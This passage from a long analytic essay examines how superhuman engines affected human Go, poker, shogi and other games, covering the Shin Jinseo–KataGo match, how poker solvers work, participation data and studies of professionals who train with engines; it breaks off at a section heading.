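Shin had two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move, a kind of handicap that stronger players commonly give weaker ones. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Go Player Shin Jinseo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026), and games between well-matched professionals are often decided by a few points. Shin chose the handicap himself. He told the Korea Baduk Association that beating today's AI on even terms was impossible, that three stones would probably favour him and that two would be worth a try.

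The time limits also helped Shin. According to Lee Ha-young, he had five hours a game plus one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted 299 moves and took 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo played about 150 of those moves, so it used at most 50 minutes, which left Shin at least four hours.

He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He started each game about 17 points ahead, so KataGo took back roughly 12 points in the second game, 5 or 6 in the third, and the whole lead in the first. These figures are rough because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety, as Shin did by avoiding fights and closing the position down early. Still, KataGo outplayed him from the first move to the last in all three games, even with 20 seconds a move. The result is consistent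 with engines being superhuman at Go.

Shin's result was still an achievement. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026) cites Korean press reports that KataGo had previously easily beaten professionals who took two stones, and that experts thought one win would count as success for Shin. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that the best human, given plenty of time to think, is now about two stones weaker than an engine playing quickly.

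The organisers paid Shin 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, a total of 250 million won, or roughly $165,000. He also received a car worth about 100 million won. Lee Sedol had earned $170,000 for his five games in 2016, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so the cash a champion could earn by playing a machine had barely changed.

A maths textbook publisher and a business newspaper sponsored the 2026 match, and Korean television showed every game live. In *Ten Years after AlphaGo*, Jeong (2026) cites a video commentary by the Romanian professional Cătălin Țăranu as a sign of interest abroad, but this is weak evidence of a large audience, and the column also praises the sponsor's textbooks. The 2016 match reached far more people. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that tens of millions watched it live in China, according to Digital Trends'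 *Google reflects on 'man vs. machine' Go series*.

### How many people play

Go has the same problem as chess with its 605 million players: people quote figures that count different things.

| Date | Place | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Japan | 8 million | Go fans, in an appeal for signatures |
| 1990s | Korea | 10 million | players, according to people in the Go industry |
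| 2011 | Korea | 7.7 million | players, in an official estimate |
| 2013 | Korea | 25% | people who know how to play |
| 2016 | Korea | 5–10% | regular players, according to "some" |
| 2019 | Shanghai | over 200,000 | children learning Go |
| 2024 | Korea | 3.2% at most | people whose favourite hobby is Go |

The Korean figures for the 1990s and 2013 come from *Lee-AlphaGo match puts go under spotlight*, a 2016 news story, which took the 2013 figure from the pollster Gallup Korea. People in the industry told its reporter that the number of players had fallen since the 1990s. The official estimate in between is from Fairbairn (2011), *The shape of go in Korea*. The figure of 7.7 million was about 16 per cent of the population.

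These figures do not prove a steep fall in the number of Go players in Korea, although they appear to show one. Ten million people were about 22 per cent of Koreans in the 1990s. If that figure included everyone who knew the rules, it is no higher than Gallup's 25 per cent for 2013. Gallup also found that more than half of those who could play were beginners, so far fewer people played often. The best evidence that Go was already declining in Korea before AlphaGo is the industry's own statements, which are credible because industries seldom exaggerate their own decline.

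The trend is clearer in Japan. Asia Pacific Memo wrote in 2016 that the number of players had fallen steadily since 2003, when *Hikaru no Go*, a comic about a boy who learns the game from a ghost, ended. Hayashi found in a thesis on sports and sports manga that the comic had a very large influence on how many people played. In *Revitalising the Shogi Population in Kochi Prefecture*, Yamamoto (2015) used Japan's annual white paper on leisure to show that Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, both lost players between 2009 and 2013. He blamed falling birth rates and the growing choice of entertainment. Nine in ten leisure activities in Japan, not just board games, had lower participation rates in 2007 than in 1997.

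In China, by contrast, Go grew more popular for several years after AlphaGo. Hu Yuqing, a leading amateur who runs a Go school, told the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026) that the number of amateur tournaments rose from three or four a year in the early 2000s to dozens or even a hundred by 2020. According to the magazine, Go's popularity among young people may have peaked in 2019, when the 10,000 places in Shanghai's monthly grading tournament filled in under 30 seconds.

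Fewer Chinese children are learning Go now. Hu has seen new events for older players, which offer small prizes and often include a holiday. This is one teacher's view, but a decline that began three years after AlphaGo is hard to blame on it. Chinese births fell sharply after 2016 and the pandemic closed classrooms, and either could have reduced enrollment in Go schools even without engines.

### Did AlphaGo make Go more popular?

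In *8 years later*, a piece on Google's blog, Lee Sedol wrote, "After those matches, Go became even more popular in Korea" (Lee, 2024). He was writing for the company that built AlphaGo, and that same month he helped it celebrate 20 years in Korea.

Interest in Go rose in Korea in 2016. Hassabis reported a jump in sales of Go boards there, and the head of the Go club at Ewha Womans University in Seoul said she was sure applications were much higher that term. There is much less evidence that the enthusiasm lasted. When Gallup Korea asked 1,777 people in 2024 to name their favourite hobby, Go was not in the top ten, and the tenth-placed hobby had 3.2 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *Golf Stands at a Crossroads of Popularization*. Many people play Go without calling it their favourite hobby, but a lasting craze would probably have put it on the list.

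Go returned to the news in 2023 because of *The Glory*, a television drama whose heroine learns the game as part of her plan for revenge. Asia Economy's *'The Glory' Song Hye-kyo, Meticulously Preparing Revenge While Playing Baduk* credits the series with reviving interest, which implies interest had faded since 2016.

### What Go adds to the four explanations

Coincidence is the best explanation for the changes in the number of players. In Japan the number began falling at least a decade before AlphaGo, and the likely causes of the decline there and in Korea are the end of a popular comic, fewer children and competition from other entertainment. In China the number kept growing after 2016, then stopped for reasons that also seem unrelated to the game.

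Go fits the aid explanation poorly. It has free engines stronger than any human, and television broadcasts show each player's chance of winning, much like the evaluation bar in chess. Professionals study with engines every day, and many have changed how they open the game. Yet the public has not returned to Go in Korea or Japan. If engines helped chess grow, something else had to bring in the new players first.

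The preference explanation holds up at the top of the profession. Sponsors pay Shin even though KataGo is free, and a newspaper that wanted a contest involving KataGo paid a human to play against it. It is harder to tell whose preference this is. Much of the new money in chess follows an online audience, but in Go, companies, newspapers and governments decide what to fund, and they may care more about national prestige or publicity than about what viewers would choose. A loyal sponsor can keep champions well paid while the public loses interest, and a newspaper's money troubles can cut a champion's prize by two-thirds without any change in engine strength.

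Rules still bar engines from professional tournaments, so Go can't show any better than chess can whether these tournaments remain human because people prefer human players or because engines are excluded. The exhibition against KataGo shows only that organisers will include a machine when it makes a good opponent, and that they now have to handicap it to make the game competitive.

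## Poker since solvers: live tournaments, online play and strategy

Poker professionals live mainly on money that other players lose, whereas a Go champion can live on sponsorship. The casino or website that hosts a poker game charges the players a fee, called the rake, and they win money only from one another. A professional therefore needs weaker opponents who keep coming back, and has to beat them by more than the rake. A program that plays in a poker game takes money directly from the other players, unlike a chess engine used in a broadcast.

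### Who loses the money

Players' entry fees fund the prizes in the Main Event of the World Series of Poker, an annual festival in Las Vegas. Entry costs $10,000. In 2026 the event had 9,208 entries and a prize pool of $85,634,400, according to PokerNews' *WSOP Main Event Payouts Announced* (2026), so about $700 of each fee did not go into the prizes. The top 1,382 players received at least $15,000 each, and the other 7,826, or 85 per cent of the field, got nothing back. The prize pool was 34 times the purse for the 2024 world chess championship and needed no sponsor.

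Skilled players win a disproportionate share of the prize money. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) compared players they had identified beforehand as highly skilled with everyone else at the 2010 World Series of Poker. The skilled players averaged a return of more than 30 per cent on their entry fees, while the rest lost about 15 per cent.

Online poker depends on a small number of heavy players. Fiedler (2012), in *The Gambling Habits of Online Poker Players*, found that 1 per cent of players accounted for 60 per cent of playing volume, and 10 per cent for 91 per cent. Some of these heavy players were professionals and some probably had a gambling problem, but he could not tell the two groups apart from his data.

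### Libratus and Pluribus

Both programs played no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and all players share five cards on the table. After four rounds of betting, the best hand wins the pot, unless all but one player have folded. Two players must bet at the start of each hand, and the larger of these bets is called the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand so that they can compare games at different stakes.

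Few professionals expected to lose. In 2015 an earlier program, Claudico, had lost to four of them by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. Luck matters so much in poker that even this result was on the edge of statistical significance, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

The four professionals who lost to Libratus in 2017, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, were specialists in the two-player game. They shared $200,000 for the 20-day match, and most of it depended on how well each did against the program, so they had reason to try. Libratus beat each of them individually. It won an average of nearly $15 a hand, or 147 thousandths of the $100 big blind, and Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002. Each night Libratus computed better replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most, so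 their search for its weaknesses helped to fix them. It did little to exploit the professionals' own mistakes.

Noam Brown later recalled that people "literally did not believe it was possible" to beat top players by such a margin, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The program's style also surprised them, especially its overbets, which are bets larger than the pot.

Pluribus extended the result to six-player poker, the most common format. In the main experiment in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, chosen each day from a pool of 13. All 13 had won more than $1 million at poker, and one, Greg Merson, had won the 2012 Main Event. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction to remove some of the luck. In a second experiment,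 Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which beat them by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

If each chip had been worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour in the main experiment, according to Facebook, which helped to develop it. Few people play for such stakes. With a $2 big blind, the same rate comes to about 10 cents a hand, or $19 an hour at the same speed, before rake. The standard error was 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about half the measured rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to twice that rate. The data are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals, but they give only a rough idea of how much better.

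Computing the program's basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing time. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money. Computing costs this low were no longer much of an obstacle to putting a strong program in an online game, so keeping it out depended on rules and detection.

### How a solver works

Solvers that run on a home computer went on sale around 2015. They use the same family of methods as Libratus and Pluribus.

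To study a situation, the player first enters the shared cards, the pot size, the chips each side has left (the stacks) and the bet sizes the program may consider. The player also enters each side's range, meaning every hand that side could hold and how likely each one is. For example, someone who raised before the first shared cards were dealt is more likely to hold a pair of aces than someone who only called.

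The program then plays the situation against itself, at first choosing at random. After each round it calculates, for every hand and every decision, how much more or less each alternative would have won against the other side's current strategy. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called regret. In the next round it chooses actions with higher regret more often. If the bettor bluffs too much, the other side's regret for calling rises, so it calls more often. Bluffing then loses money, and the bettor bluffs less.

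The strategies can swing back and forth in this way, but in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, their average over all the rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The program can also calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against the current average, and the user stops it when that amount is small enough.

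The resulting strategy usually mixes actions. With the same hand, a player might bet 40 per cent of the time and check (decline to bet) the other 60 per cent. If players always bet strong hands and always checked weak ones, an opponent could tell which kind they held.

Solvers have two important limits. First, a solver's answer is only as good as the ranges of hands it assumes, because wrong ranges make it solve a different problem. Second, the guarantee against losing holds only for two players. With three or more, each player can compute an equilibrium, but their combined strategies may not form one. Pluribus won without such a guarantee.

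### A pot-sized bet on the last card

The simplest useful case has $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. The bettor is equally likely to have a hand that certainly wins or one that certainly loses. The caller's hand beats only the losing one. The bettor can check or bet $100. If the bettor bets, the caller can call or fold.

A bluff that wins $100 if the opponent folds and loses $100 if the opponent calls breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. If the opponent calls less often, the bettor profits from bluffing with every losing hand, so the opponent must call half the time to prevent this.

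The caller risks $100 to win $200, which is the pot plus the bet. If a fraction *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

200*q* = 100(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1/3

The bettor should therefore have one bluff for every two winning hands, which means betting all the winning hands and half of the losing ones. For a bet *B* into a pot *P*, the opponent calls *P*/(*P* + *B*) of the time and bluffs make up *B*/(*P* + 2*B*) of the bets, a share that rises with the size of the bet.

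The table gives the bettor's average winnings, in dollars, against callers who call too little, the right amount and too much.

| Bettor's strategy | Calls 30% | Calls 50% | Calls 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Bluffs with half the losing hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluffs with every losing hand | 85 | 75 | 65 |

The balanced strategy wins $75 whatever the caller does, compared with $50 if the bettor never bets. But in this example it makes no extra money from a caller's mistake. A bettor who knows that the caller calls too often can stop bluffing and win $85. If the caller notices and starts folding, the bettor wins only $65.

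In a full game, balanced play profits from many kinds of error, as Libratus showed. But a professional whose income depends on weak opponents has good reason to deviate from balanced play.

### How professionals adapted

Professionals now study with solvers, much as Go professionals study with KataGo. Nobody can memorise a mixed strategy for every situation, so they learn patterns that apply to many. Some of these patterns overturned old advice. Pluribus's play confirmed the common view that it is usually a mistake to enter a pot by just matching the big blind. But it often made a "donk bet", opening the betting after only calling in the previous round, which professionals had regarded as a beginner's error.

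Solver study is mainly defensive against strong opponents. Against weak ones, knowing the balanced strategy helps a professional see where they depart from it, and the profit comes from adjusting to those departures. Recreational players are less likely than professionals to notice the adjustment and respond.

Professionals can also choose which games to enter. Solver theory is strongest in the two-player game, where a player facing a stronger opponent has no one else to win from. Large tournaments attract many more weak players. Stack sizes and payouts also keep changing during these tournaments, so what a player studied for one situation applies less exactly to the next.

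French data are consistent with a move towards tournaments, though they cover all players. *Bilan du marché des jeux d'argent et de hasard 2025*, the French regulator's report, shows that cash games, in which players can leave with their chips at any time, fell from 27 per cent of online poker revenue in 2020 to 19 per cent in 2025. Tournaments accounted for all of the growth in 2025. The regulator suggests that cash games have had too little innovation, while tournaments gained new features such as random prizes for knocking out an opponent. Fear of solver-trained opponents could also drive people from cash games, but the report has no evidence on that.

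### Tournament entries and poker revenue

The Main Event is the best-known measure of poker's popularity. The table shows its entries alongside the revenue of Nevada's poker rooms each February and the annual revenue of New Jersey's legal poker sites. The revenue figures come from the Center for Gaming Research's *Nevada Poker, 2004-2026* (2026) and *United States Online Gaming* (2026). The table uses February for Nevada because the World Series raises the state's total in the months when it is held. Revenue is in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

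| Year | Main Event entries | Nevada, February | New Jersey online, year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 839 | – | – |
| 2004 | 2,576 | 6.7 | – |
| 2005 | 5,619 | 9.9 | – |
| 2006 | 8,773 | 12.4 | – |
| 2007 | 6,358 | 13.2 | – |
| 2008 | 6,844 | 13.2 | – |
| 2009 | 6,494 | 11.3 | – |
| 2010 | 7,319 | 10.7 | – |
| 2011 | 6,865 | 9.9 | – |
| 2012 | 6,598 | 10.0 | – |
| 2013 | 6,352 | 9.3 | – |
| 2014 | 6,683 | 9.3 | 29.1 |
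| 2015 | 6,420 | 8.5 | 23.8 |
| 2016 | 6,737 | 9.0 | 26.5 |
| 2017 | 7,221 | 8.8 | 24.3 |
| 2018 | 7,874 | 9.0 | 21.4 |
| 2019 | 8,569 | 9.3 | 20.9 |
| 2020 | 1,379 | 10.7 | 38.8 |
| 2021 | 6,650 | 5.9 | 29.9 |
| 2022 | 8,663 | 12.5 | 35.4 |
| 2023 | 10,043 | 13.9 | 28.9 |
| 2024 | 10,112 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| 2025 | 9,735 | 12.0 | 30.3 |
| 2026 | 9,208 | 12.2 | – |

The pandemic caused the low entries in 2020, when the event was partly online, and the surge in New Jersey. New Jersey's 2022 figure includes $10.2 million for December, more than four times a normal month, which looks like a one-off payment or a mistake. Nevada's totals include a small amount of online play.

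The World Series of Poker Main Event first drew more than 10,000 entries in 2023, and did so again in 2024. Entries have fallen by 9 per cent since then, but the 2026 field was still the fourth largest ever, according to *WSOP Main Event Registration Closes; How Big Did it Get?* (Sofen, 2026). The entry fee has helped, because it has been $10,000 since 1972 and inflation makes it cheaper in real terms every year. The 2026 fee was worth roughly $6,000 in 2006 money.

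The Main Event may also be a poor guide to how smaller tournaments are doing. Sofen's site, PokerNews, reported in February 2026 that the main event of the once prominent LA Poker Classic had drawn just 50 entries.

### US law and machines

The early boom followed the 2003 Main Event win of Chris Moneymaker, an amateur who had qualified through an $86 online tournament. Poker websites then sent thousands of players to Las Vegas through similar tournaments. A US law of October 2006 curtailed online gambling, including these qualifiers, and Main Event entries fell by more than a quarter the following summer. Nevada's poker rooms, which did not depend on online qualifiers, earned slightly more in February 2007 than a year earlier.

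The second legal shock came in April 2011, when federal indictments closed the biggest poker sites to Americans. Until then, the United States had supplied 27 per cent of the world's online poker revenue, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013). About 1.4 million American players had each generated an average of $686 a year for the sites. The indictments cut them off from international games, so players elsewhere lost opponents too.

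Online poker was shrinking before solvers became common. The average number of people in online cash games fell 21 per cent, from 52,242 in April 2012 to 41,139 in April 2015. Card Player's *Smaller Online Poker Player Pools Show Global Market Slowdown* (2015) attributed the decline to the division of players into separate national pools, above all the closed American one. Nevada's poker revenue was 35 per cent lower in February 2015 than in February 2008, and the number of tables fell from 901 to 660 over the same period, which began with a severe recession.

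Live poker did better after solvers went on sale and after Libratus won, which suggests that machines did not ruin the game. Main Event entries rose by 50 per cent between 2016 and 2024. Nevada's poker revenue has grown about as fast as prices since 2015, although the number of tables has kept falling, to 477 in February 2026.

The evidence from online poker is less reassuring. New Jersey's online poker revenue fell by 28 per cent between 2014 and 2019, and in 2025 it was only slightly higher than in 2014, a substantial fall after inflation. Over the same period, revenue from the state's other online casino games grew from $94 million to $2.9 billion. In Britain, the number of online poker bets fell by 8 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while slot play rose by 7 per cent, according to the Gambling Commission. Solvers, or suspicion of hidden programs, may have put some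 people off. But casino games also compete for the same customers and can be played without waiting for opponents, and these figures can't separate the two possible causes.

Online poker can still grow, as it did in France in 2025. The number of players there rose by 15 per cent to 1.9 million, and revenue rose by 6.5 per cent to €525 million. Most of the players also bet on sport, and the number who only play poker fell slightly.

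### Are weaker players losing faster?

If professionals have improved by studying solvers and recreational players have not, weaker players should lose their money faster. This is plausible, but no published data seem to test it.

Operators' revenue does not measure how much players lose to one another, because it consists of the fee, or rake, that the sites collect. In France, revenue per poker account fell by 8.6 per cent in 2025, which the regulator attributes to new players who stake less. Faster losses could reduce the sites' income, because a player who goes broke sooner pays less rake.

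A better test would repeat Levitt and Miles's comparison on a recent World Series. If the skilled group's return had risen well above 30 per cent, or the others' losses had grown beyond 15 per cent, solvers would be a likely cause. The test would be imperfect because the mix of entrants has changed since 2010 and amateurs can buy solvers too. Records of individual hands played online would give a more direct measure of how fast the weakest players lose.

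Professional incomes are just as hard to trace. Public rankings add up tournament prizes without subtracting entry fees, so a player who pays $500,000 in fees to win $400,000 is listed as a $400,000 winner. Many professionals also sell shares in their results to backers, and their cash-game winnings appear in no public record. The rankings therefore cannot show whether the typical professional earns less than before solvers, or how many have left the game. Poker sites have records that could answer much of this for online play, but none appears to have published data covering many years.

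## Other games that machines mastered

Writers who find hope for human work in games usually cite chess. A sceptic who replied to one of them online called chess a cherry-picked example, and asked whether backgammon, checkers, Arimaa or shogi had boomed after machines mastered them, or whether StarCraft II was enjoying a revival. The sceptic also argued that chess drew a burst of attention after Deep Blue, drifted for about a decade and grew only when streaming and *The Queen's Gambit* arrived. That account fits the dates of the chess boom.

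Choosing examples selectively can mislead a great deal. Suppose engines have no effect on popularity, and each game has a one in four chance (an invented figure) of booming at some point in the next 25 years. Among eight such games, the chance that at least one booms is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent. Someone looking for a success will nearly always find one, and someone looking for a failure will find one just as easily, so the sceptic's list needs checking too.

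### The record, game by game

| Game | When machines passed the best players | Participation or prize money | Main outside event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Mid-1990s | No counts covering both periods | Online poker boom from 2003 |
| Checkers | 1994 | No counts covering both periods | Illness and death of its greatest player, 1994–95 |
| Othello | 1997 | Fewer players in Japan, 2009–13 | Fewer children, more entertainment |
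| Arimaa | 2015 | No counts covering both periods | None obvious |
| Shogi | 2017 | Fewer players in Japan, 2009–13; 5.1% of people in 2021, 4.2% in 2025 | Rise of Fujii Sota, online broadcasts |
| Dota 2 | 2019, under restricted rules | Top prize fund $34 million in 2019, $40 million in 2021, about $3 million in 2023 | Publisher changed how it raised the money |
| StarCraft II | Not by 2019 | Not a test | Publisher stopped making paid additions in 2020 |
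| Bridge | No agreed date | Not a test | – |

Nobody seems to have published figures for backgammon, checkers or Arimaa that cover the years before and after machines surpassed human players. Checkers and Arimaa would be hard tests of whether human competition survives superhuman machines. In 1994 the Canadian program Chinook took a world title from Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in four decades. Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws and died the following year. In 2007 Chinook's makers proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that chess would never be solved in this way because it is far too complex. People still play checkers, but there is no way to tell how many gave it up.

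Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa in the early 2000s to be easy for people and hard for programs, and offered a prize to anyone whose program could beat the best humans. David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, won it in 2015. Because Arimaa was designed to be hard for programs, it had more reason than other games to lose its appeal when a machine won. But its following has always been small, and without player counts there is only anecdotal evidence of what happened to it afterward.

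Machines have not yet mastered StarCraft II or bridge. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active StarCraft II players in 2019 but did not overtake the very best, so any decline in that game is weak evidence of what happens after machines win. In bridge, which became an official Asian Games event in 2018, the French program NooK beat eight world champions in 2022, but only at playing out the cards. It skipped the bidding, in which partners exchange information about their hands.

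### Shogi and Fujii Sota

Shogi is the best documented of the other games. Unlike chess players, shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which gives a program many more moves to consider. In March 2013 the program Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, who became the first active professional to lose a public match to a computer, according to The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). In 2017 Ponanza won both its games against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin, one of the game's most prestigious titles.

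Engines have since moved much further ahead. Sugimura, in *The Present as Depicted by Shogi AI*, reports that by 2022 his own engine, Suisho, was beating Ponanza more than 99 per cent of the time. A 99 per cent score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 800 points, roughly the gap between Carlsen at his peak and a modern chess engine. Sugimura denies that shogi has declined as a result.

Shogi attracted great attention just as Ponanza was beating the Meijin. Fujii Sota had turned professional on 1 October 2016, aged 14, and by 26 June 2017 he had won 29 official games in a row, according to Aichi Prefecture's profile of him. That broke a 30-year-old record. Foreign Press Center Japan's *Junior High School Prodigy Saves Shogi* (2017) reported a sudden burst of interest. The shogi world needed good news, because in the month Fujii turned professional the game's association had punished a leading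 player over a false accusation of consulting a program.

New broadcasters also helped shogi. *New Media and the Changing Relationship between Shogi and Its Fans*, a Japanese study, describes how the internet company Dwango used the game to attract older subscribers and large advertisers. One ten-hour stream showed two top professionals playing in a baseball stadium with cars for pieces, and drew more than 500,000 views. Dwango later sponsored a new human tournament, which became one of the major titles. AbemaTV, an internet television station opened in April 2016, staged a series of seven games between Fujii and established professionals.

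Dwango's video site had also sponsored and streamed matches between professionals and programs, so shogi may have gained a title sponsor partly because machines had become interesting opponents. That effect cannot be separated from Fujii's, because the public saw both on the same screens in the same years.

A shogi professional told Kuwait Times' *Gawky teen star wins new fans for Japan's game of generals* that the number of people who follow professional games without playing themselves had increased markedly. But annual surveys of leisure in Japan show that the share of people who play has fallen. The table gives the percentage of people aged 15 to 79 who did each activity at least once in the year.

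| Activity | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogi | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Go | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mahjong | – | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Cards, Othello and similar games | – | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| Video games at home | – | 21.6 | 20.9 |

The 2025 figures come from Japan Productivity Center's *Leisure White Paper 2026* and the 2023 figures from the 2024 edition. The Sasakawa Sports Foundation's *Sports Life Data 2022* reproduces the 2021 figures for shogi and Go. The 2025 survey had 3,279 respondents, so about 138 played shogi and 33 played Go. With samples that small, chance could just about explain the whole fall in shogi playing since 2021.

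If the fall is real, it seems to be part of a wider decline. Between 2023 and 2025 shogi lost about 11 per cent of its players, mahjong 10 per cent, and cards, Othello and similar games 13 per cent. The remaining shogi players played more often, 18 times a year on average, up from 15, so the total amount of play did not shrink. None of these figures covers 2014 to 2020, so a surge of new players in 2017 could have come and gone without showing up in them.

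Shogi also shows that the number of professionals is a poor measure of demand. Japan had about 160 active professionals when Kuwait Times described the craze. Their association pays them a salary, and they can also earn prize money and commentary fees. Apprentices must reach first dan by 21 and fourth dan by 26 to become professionals. Because the association's rules limit the number of professionals, that number could stay level even if demand rose or fell.

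Fujii, at the top, earned an estimated 186 million yen in 2023, or about $1.3 million, according to Statista's *Highest earning professional Shogi players in Japan in 2023*. Work at the bottom looked much less secure even before Fujii turned professional. Yamamoto visited three shogi classes in Kochi, a provincial city. One charged 750 yen for a four-hour session and usually had two to four pupils. At another, run by a newspaper, several teachers had once taught pupils one to one, but a single teacher now played them all at once and feared the class might close. Yamamoto thought online play had drawn young people away, since it is free at any hour and players can quickly find an opponent of equal strength. That opponent is usually another person, so these teachers were competing with the internet more than with engines.

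### Why comparing before and after misleads

The effect of superhuman engines on a game's popularity is the difference between how popular the game is now and how popular it would be without them. Nobody can observe the second. A before-and-after comparison uses the game's earlier popularity as an estimate, which is accurate only if its popularity would otherwise have stayed the same.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. They played a version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The prize fund at the world championship rose from about $25 million in 2018 to $34 million a few months after the defeat, and to $40 million at the next championship, in 2021. By 2023 it had dropped to about $3 million. Neither the rise nor the fall is evidence about the effect of AI. The publisher, Valve,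 had raised most of the money by selling players a seasonal package of in-game items, and it dropped the package in 2023.

A better method compares the game with a similar one that machines have not mastered:

estimated effect = change in the mastered game − change in the similar game

If a game falls from 100,000 players to 80,000 after an engine wins, while a similar game without a strong engine falls from 100,000 to 70,000, the engine's estimated effect is 10,000 more players, even though the game shrank. If the first game had instead grown to 130,000 and the other to 150,000, the estimated effect would be 20,000 fewer players, despite the growth.

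Such an estimate is not very useful unless the two games were following similar trends beforehand, so that one is a fair guide to what the other would have done. The date of the machine's victory also has to be clear, which it is not in chess, because engines pulled ahead over several years. Nothing else should have affected only one of the games at about the same time, as Fujii's winning streak affected shogi.

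Shogi and Go in Japan are nearly comparable because both have newspaper sponsors and appear in the same leisure survey. But machines passed the best Go players in 2016 and the best shogi players in 2017, so neither can represent a game without superhuman engines. Bridge and chess could be compared for the years after 1997, since both have clubs, ratings and national federations. But bridge players tend to be much older, so a fall in their numbers might reflect only their age.

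Yamamoto comes closest to a comparison, finding that chess, Othello and backgammon were losing players in Japan at the same time as shogi and Go. Programs were already superhuman at the first three, but until 2013 no active shogi professional had lost a public match to one, and the top Go professionals were still stronger than programs. All five games lost players anyway, which points to shared causes. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yamamoto did not say how much each game declined, and engines might have driven players away from chess, Othello and backgammon well before 2009.

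### Survival and growth

Games generally seem to survive after machines master them, and every game in the first table still has players. But survival doesn't require much, because a few thousand enthusiasts can keep a game alive without paying anyone to play it.

Few of these games grew after machines surpassed human players. Online chess, the biggest live poker tournament and shogi's audience all did, but outside events explain much of the growth in chess and shogi. The sceptic is right that chess is an unusually favourable example. But the other games do not show that engines drive people away, because the declines with usable figures either began before the machines won or match declines in other pastimes.

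The available figures probably make games as a group look healthier than they are. Rich federations and loyal sponsors keep membership lists and commission surveys, while the organizers of a game that is losing players may stop counting them. Backgammon, checkers and Arimaa may have held steady or lost most of their players, and the lack of figures for them is the biggest gap in the case for optimism.

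## What game records show about players who train with engines

Chess, Go and shogi players have recorded their serious games for generations, and engines can now grade the moves, even in games played long before engines existed. Researchers can use these grades to test one prediction of the aid explanation, that human play should improve once people can train with engines.

### How an engine grades a human move

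Researchers use an engine to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move the player made in a recorded game and after the move the engine prefers. The difference is the player's error. If Black's move gives a 49 per cent chance of winning and the engine's move would have given 52 per cent, the error is 3 percentage points. A player who always finds the engine's move has an average error of zero. Players are not allowed to consult engines during professional games, so if their errors shrink after a new engine comes out, they must have either learned something beforehand or cheated.

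A player who studies with an engine learns the kinds of moves that engines rate highly. This matters little when the engine is superhuman, because its moves are usually better than a human's. But the engine rates moves as if both sides will keep playing like engines, so it can undervalue a move that a human opponent would find hard to answer. When one side is far ahead, even a poor move hardly changes the likely result.

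### Professional Go before and after February 2017

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 24,973 professional Go games that 1,241 players played from 2015 to 2019. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but players could not use it themselves. An update in February 2017 made Leela the first public Go engine stronger than any human, so Choi and colleagues compared games played before and after that month. Their main analysis covers only the opening, so they used a later engine, Leela Zero, to grade 30 moves from each game, or 749,190 in total.

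Before the update, the average opening move cost 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards it cost 0.756 points less, a fall of about 30 per cent. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the total cost of a player's opening fell from about 37 points to 26. (Neither player's chances really dropped that far, because the opponent was making costly moves too.)

The number of big errors fell by 33.7 per cent, from about one every six games per player to one every nine, and the worst mistake in a game became 21.9 per cent smaller. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's winning chance dropped by 10 points or more from one of that player's moves to the next. Professionals make far more errors than that in a whole game, so these counts presumably also cover only the opening.

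The improvement was about 0.22 points in the first full quarter after the update and then grew by about 0.12 points each quarter, as one would expect if players were learning. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, had no such effect.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Every professional could use Leela, and no records show who did. Choi and colleagues therefore compared players who probably used engines more with those who probably used them less. Players under 27 and older players had followed similar paths before 2017, but the younger group then improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more. An earlier version of the paper, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), compared players in China and Korea, which had hosted AlphaGo matches, with players in Japan, which had not. The Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points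 more.

Older players and Japanese players also used engines, so these differences probably understate the full effect of engines. But anything else that helped young, Chinese or Korean players after 2017 would make that effect look larger than it was.

### Copied openings or better judgement

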